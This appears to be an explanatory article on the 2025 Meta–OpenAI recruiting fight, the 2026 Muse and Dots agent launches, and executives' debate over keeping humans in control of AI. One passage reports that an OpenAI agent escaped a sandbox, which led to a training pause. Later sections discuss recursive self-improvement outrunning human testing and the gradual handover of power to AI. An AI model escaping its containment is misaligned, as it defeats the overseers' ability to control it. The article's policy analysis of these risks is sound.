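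The memo included notes from seven other OpenAI leaders. One told employees to push back if Meta made "ridiculous exploding offers", meaning offers that expire soon after they are made. Most of OpenAI was about to take a week off, after some employees had reportedly been working up to 80 hours a week. Another leader warned that Meta would use the break to press people to decide quickly and alone. In *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*, Wilkins describes the break as Altman's response to the departures, but an OpenAI product manager said the company had planned it beforehand.

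Chen's burglary comparison is a poor description of what happened, though it probably conveys how he felt. Researchers can change jobs, and OpenAI had hired the Zurich team away from Google only seven months earlier. The memo was more useful in its criticism of OpenAI itself, which Chen thought had become too absorbed in regular product releases and in keeping up with competitors. He called the skirmishes with Meta a "side quest" and said the "main quest" was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people's abilities in every area.

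### "Missionaries will beat mercenaries"

Altman sent his own Slack message on June 30, the day Zuckerberg announced the hires, and it also leaked to Wired. In it, he gave researchers four reasons to turn down Meta's very large pay offers.

First, Altman wrote that Meta had missed the people it wanted most. It had hired "a few great people for sure", but "had to go quite far down their list". He said he had lost track of how many OpenAI employees Meta had tried to make its chief scientist. On the podcast, he had claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. By June 30 that was hard to maintain, and his new claim depends on Meta's private ranking of candidates, which outsiders can't check. Chen later gave it some support on the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, saying that Meta had pursued half of the people who reported directly to him (Roytburg, 2025). But Chen was on Altman's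 side, and he was speaking months afterward.

His second reason was that Meta's methods would "lead to very deep cultural problems". On the podcast he had objected to people joining a company for "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp". Colleagues may well resent newcomers who earn many times more than they do, and people who came for the money have less reason to stay once they have it. But he led a competitor, and he made this prediction when Meta's lab was only hours old.

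The third was financial. Altman believed there was "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock". OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025 and Meta more than $1.8 trillion in June, so OpenAI could double in value by adding a sixth as much as Meta would need to. But Meta's employees could sell their shares on the open market, and *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the price closed at a record $738.09 on the day Altman wrote. OpenAI was still private, so its shares were a riskier way to be paid, though they might have had more room to rise.

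Altman's last reason was commitment. He wrote that building AGI well was OpenAI's "top thing, and always will be", whereas other companies treated it as a means to some other goal. He said OpenAI would still be working on it after Meta had moved on to "their next flavor of the week". He was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was, and although there would always be some mercenaries, he wrote, "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Meta had renamed itself in 2021 to show its commitment to virtual reality, which gives his charge some support. OpenAI's own record was also open to criticism. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*, points to the company's move toward a for-profit structure and its work for the US Department of Defense.

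In the same message, Altman said that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organization. Jackson complains that Altman calls Meta's cash offers mercenary but treats OpenAI's as part of the mission. That is a little unfair, because people can believe in a mission and still want to be paid properly, and Altman wanted any raises to go to researchers "fairly and not just for people who Meta happened to target". Paying everyone more also avoids teaching employees that the way to get a raise is to solicit an offer from Meta.

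But OpenAI was apparently competing on pay too. Bosworth had accused Altman of countering Meta's offers, and Quartz describes last-minute counteroffers and personalized efforts to keep people. OpenAI's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, which was more than its revenue. Altman's appeal to stock was also an appeal to self-interest, so the employees he called missionaries would be very well paid at either company.

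The published parts of the message don't mention Wang. Altman criticized Meta and, by implication, Zuckerberg, who was contacting researchers himself, inviting them to his homes and, in one much-repeated story, bringing soup. Altman may have been sparing an old friend, or he may have thought that Zuckerberg, not Wang, was making the offers. Wang doesn't seem to have answered him publicly that summer. In May 2026 Wang gave his first interview about his time at Meta, and Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) lists his "personal beef with Sam Altman" among the subjects.

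### Meta's case

Meta offered researchers more than money. In his June 30 memo, Zuckerberg promised a "small talent-dense effort", much as Wang had recommended in April. It would start on a new generation of models and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He argued that Meta could afford more computing power than smaller labs and had more experience building products for billions of people.

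In a mid-July interview with The Information's video program TITV, Mark Zuckerberg said people recruited to other parts of Meta used to ask how large their job would be. AI researchers, he said, asked for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips used to train AI models), as quoted in The Hans India's *Zuckerberg Says AI Talent Wants More GPUs, Less Bureaucracy*. He thought reporters had paid too little attention to computing power per researcher as a reason to join, and mentioned "a clean slate" as another, according to Shein (2025), in *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*.

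It's a reasonable argument, because a researcher with an untested idea often has to compete with colleagues for chips to try it on, and chips are easier to get on a small team with a huge budget. But some OpenAI employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta as they already had.

Zuckerberg also defended the pay, saying that if a company is going to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, it makes sense to do whatever it takes to get the best 50 to 70 researchers. If Meta had paid 70 people $300 million each over four years, which is far more than anyone reported, the total would have been $5.25 billion a year, or about 8% of the low end of the $64 billion to $72 billion it planned to spend on data centers in 2025. Making the chips even 10% more productive would have been worth more than the researchers' pay.

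Meta's large offers made sense only if very few people could do the work. Fortune (2025) cited estimates that about 2,000 people in the world could push large language models forward, and described OpenAI's efforts to train new researchers instead of outbidding Meta. According to Ma (2025), Altman told CNBC in August that this was "the most intense talent market I have seen in my career", but he estimated that "many thousands of people" could make the key discoveries if companies could find them. If he was right, Meta was paying a premium for well-known researchers, though a wider search would have taken time and Meta was in a hurry.

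### The chief scientist and the first returns

Wang was chief AI officer. Jackson's article is wrong that he got the chief scientist title Altman had mentioned. On July 25, Zuckerberg announced that MSL's chief scientist would be Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI the month before. Zhao would set the lab's research agenda and report to Alexandr Wang, according to Echo Wang's (2025) Reuters article, *Meta names ChatGPT co-creator as chief scientist of Superintelligence Lab*. Yann LeCun, a longtime Meta researcher, would remain chief scientist of FAIR, the company's older research group, and would also report to Alexandr Wang.

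Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had been the lab's "lead scientist from day one" and that the announcement only formalized this. According to the Bloomberg story *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025), Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months. That supports Altman's statement that Meta had approached several people from OpenAI about the post, though Meta did eventually hire one. Zhao may have been far down Meta's list, as Altman's message implied, but he was still a strong candidate who had helped create ChatGPT.

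By then, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI division in two months. In late August, Wired reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

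## Competing agents and similar words on human control, September 2025 to December 2026

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight's quick return to OpenAI was consistent with Altman's prediction that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". But people kept moving in both directions between OpenAI and Meta over the next year, and their careers rarely fit either label.

### Who moved and who moved back

Ruoming Pang is probably Altman's best example. Meta hired Pang, who had led AI model development at Apple, in July 2025 for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. He oversaw AI infrastructure at Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and left for OpenAI in February 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*. (The article calls him the head of MSL, which was Wang's job.) Pang probably gave up a lot of unvested stock by leaving after about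 seven months, so he doesn't look like a mercenary unless OpenAI made up the difference.

Two months later, Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that three leaders of OpenAI's computing effort, Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, were moving from OpenAI to Meta. They had helped OpenAI set up data centers worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

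Luke Metz also left OpenAI for Meta in August. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported that he would work under Wang. Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and had returned to OpenAI early in 2026. Meta was his third frontier lab in eight months, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

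Andrew Tulloch is even harder to classify. He worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines. In 2025 Meta offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and exceptional stock performance. He turned it down, joined Meta months later for an undisclosed amount, and told colleagues on September 9, 2026 that he was leaving. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) summarizes this history in Chinese, based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

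Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse agent and told his colleagues the next day, according to a person briefed on the matter cited in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Waiting for the launch suggests some commitment to the project, though announcing his departure so soon afterward suggests it was limited. His reasons aren't public.

OpenAI had retention problems unrelated to Wang. Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder, left OpenAI for Google in August 2026. That month, *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures* (Hess, 2026) described a string of exits while the company prepared for a stock market listing in 2027.

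Reporters write about famous researchers who leave and seldom about those who stay, so a handful of moves is weak evidence of which company kept its people better. No retention figures for Meta's 2025 recruits seem to be public. A proper test would compare what share of those recruits were still at Meta a year later with what share of the researchers who turned Meta down were still at OpenAI. The individual cases show only that each company could still hire from the other long after Altman's message.

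Altman had also predicted "very deep cultural problems" at Meta. A Wall Street Journal profile of Wang, published in Hebrew as Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), gives that prediction some support. It credits Wang with bringing Meta back into the AI race but reports that he caused resentment among its employees. Employees can resent a new boss for many reasons besides newcomers' pay, though, and the resentment didn't stop Meta from releasing a popular product.

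### Muse, Muse Wonder and Dots

The product was Muse, a personal agent: a program that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. With permission, it can send emails and shop online. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026. It quickly became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to data Witman cites from the research firm Sensor Tower.

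The models from Wang's lab took longer to catch up. On October 12 Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of them that the company called frontier-class. In June 2025 Zuckerberg had promised to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". If Meta's label is fair, it took a little over 15 months, which is close to what he promised.

OpenAI announced its competing agents, Dots, on September 29, three weeks after Muse came out. A user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. It then works in the background on its own cloud computer and gets in touch when it needs a decision (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). Altman called it "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined". Dots also work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). The day OpenAI announced Dots, Meta connected Muse to several tools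 for small businesses, so each company was moving toward the other's customers.

On the podcast where he and Wang described their first call, Zuckerberg recalled discussing a check of "$100 billion or $200 billion" in late 2025 and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang remembered Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, taking him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to say that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025. According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, having raised the bottom of that range from $115 billion since January. The 2026 forecast was about ten times the cost of the entire Scale deal.

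Altman had written that Meta would move on to "their next flavor of the week". Meta is roughly doubling its spending and shows little sign of losing interest, but it's still early. It stuck with virtual reality for years before shifting its attention.

Muse's success is weak evidence about whether missionaries or mercenaries build better AI, because the two launches differed in so many other ways. Meta could promote a free app to the billions of people who already used its services. OpenAI first offered Dots only to business customers and to subscribers on its Pro plan, which cost new customers $200 a month, so Dots could not have topped a chart of free apps however good they were. Downloads also count people who try an app once and never open it again.

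Even a fair comparison of the products wouldn't isolate the effect of culture, because Muse came from a company with far more money than most of its competitors. The people who built it also included highly paid recruits, longtime Meta employees and at least one researcher who was already planning to leave. If Muse had failed with the public, that wouldn't have proved Altman right either, since a good research team can build something people don't want.

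### The September calls for a slowdown

While the two companies were launching their agents, AI executives were arguing about whether to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for AI companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. One part would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading labs, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News.

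Altman supported slowing down but not stopping. He expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, because safety measures such as monitoring take time and money. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports an interview that month in which he said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He also asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

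OpenAI also took action, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain it. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause set OpenAI back, and any company that wanted to avoid another escape would have had reason to pause. OpenAI still launched Dots the same month as the pause.

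Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Wang doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the September calls. His silence doesn't necessarily mean he agreed with Zuckerberg, since he had little to gain from contradicting his boss in the month Muse launched. Altman's public disagreement on this question was therefore with Zuckerberg, as it had been over recruiting.

### What Altman and Wang said in November

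Altman returned to the subject in November. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports his warning that AI could go "really wrong" in two ways, one of which was people losing control of their future. On November 18 he appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He said people in Silicon Valley increasingly thought a gradual handover to AI would or should happen, and called it a "terrible idea". *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього* (Сизов, 2026) gives a long Ukrainian account of the remarks.

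Altman wanted to prevent both deliberate and accidental handovers of power to AI. A deliberate handover would be a government formally letting an AI system set its budget. An accidental one might happen if every company gave its AI a few more decisions each year because its competitors had, until nobody understood the business well enough to take the decisions back. A promise never to hand over power wouldn't prevent this, because no one would have chosen the outcome. Altman mentioned the pressure from what other companies might try, and said he and Brockman disagreed only about how to keep people in charge. Brockman thought monitoring the models would require new technology.

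Two days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed and had been open for 167 years. Wang responded on November 22 with a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving".

Wang argued that AI models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Automating this research would make recursive self-improvement possible, with AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the same. He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if this process were "fully unconstrained".

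Suppose people need three months to test a new model properly. The first generation of AI researchers takes a year to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The fourth successor takes only about six weeks to build, and the sixth about 11 days. People must either make the AI wait or let it build on a model they haven't finished testing. Making it wait is a constraint, so Wang's claim leaves room for a slower, supervised process.

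In his second claim, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Wang finds it "equally hard" to imagine people controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". This claim is stronger than his first, because the gap in ability would be a problem however carefully people handled each step on the way. Wang also wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and criticized as "lazy thinking" the AI industry's assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and the only question is how to build it safely.

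The post got more than 8 million views in half a day, according to The Next Web, and many readers were alarmed or angry. Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter Jon Favreau called it "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly pointed out that the warning came from the head of Meta's superintelligence lab and asked how many more warnings it would take. Within hours, lawmakers in Washington quoted Wang in support of a ban on the most advanced AI, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026).

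The obvious objection was that Wang was building what he was warning about. He answered, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," and argued that leadership mattered more than ever. Lichtenberg reports that Wang gave two examples: Meta had held back its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg had argued that customers, not self-improving AI, should get most of the computing power.

Neither example is very convincing. A company can delay a model because it isn't good enough, and Li had told Wang that this one "has to work". Meta would also earn back its spending by serving customers, so Zuckerberg's preference might be ordinary business sense. And "most" could mean 51%, which would leave an enormous amount of computing power for self-improvement. Wang's examples do show that a company can choose how to use its chips, which was part of his point, but he didn't commit Meta to a limit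 in these statements.

### Axios' report and Amodei's reply

On November 25 Axios connected Wang's and Altman's remarks to a disagreement with Anthropic. Citing people familiar with the company's internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would "want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he had said elsewhere that people should keep many decisions even if AI would make them better.

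Mills read the two men's comments as criticism of this view, while acknowledging that the critics had not named Anthropic. Her reading is plausible, since she had sources for the wider dispute and an Anthropic result had prompted Wang's post. But Wang complained about the AI industry and Altman about Silicon Valley, and Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told her the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Both men could have been criticizing an idea they had heard in many places, possibly including their own companies.

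Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thought Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposed government by AI but favored automation in many cases, especially where it would save lives. Axios stood by its report.

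Amodei also accused rival executives, without naming them, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Amodei had his own commercial position to protect, since Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares had just fallen below their first-day price.

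By his distinction between governing and doing a job, Muse and Dots don't make Altman or Wang a hypocrite, because someone can sell an agent that books flights and still oppose letting AI run the country. But the distinction becomes less clear as the jobs get bigger. A million agents that decide which job applicants get interviews exercise a kind of power that an agent picking a hotel doesn't, even if no single employer meant to give it to them. That is close to the accidental handover Altman had described, and letting each user set limits on an agent doesn't prevent it.

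Amodei's accusation fits Wang better than Altman. By its own account, OpenAI gave something up when it paused in September, and it had agreed to let in outside evaluators. All three men said that people should keep authority over society's future. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) described the difference as whether people might give that authority away or become unable to use it. Altman worried about both, and Wang's point about a thousandfold gap mostly concerned the second.

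### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further, writing that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should commit to the same. They proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

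Altman and Brockman's proposal addresses a weakness in Wang's appeal to leadership. A lab that holds back alone may fall behind a less careful one, so they wanted rules that applied to everyone. The proposal would also prevent, at least for a while, the thousandfold gap that Wang thought nobody could control. None of the reports suggests that Wang and Altman had coordinated.

To measure progress, OpenAI favors perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a standard score for how well a model predicts text:

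$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

The text has *N* words or word fragments, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one at position *i*. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

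Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text and divides it into pieces the same way. But no particular score corresponds to human intelligence, so someone would still have to work out which scores are dangerous. Two models with equal scores can also differ in what they do after further training, or when one has better tools. Altman and Brockman seem to recognize part of this problem, because they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.
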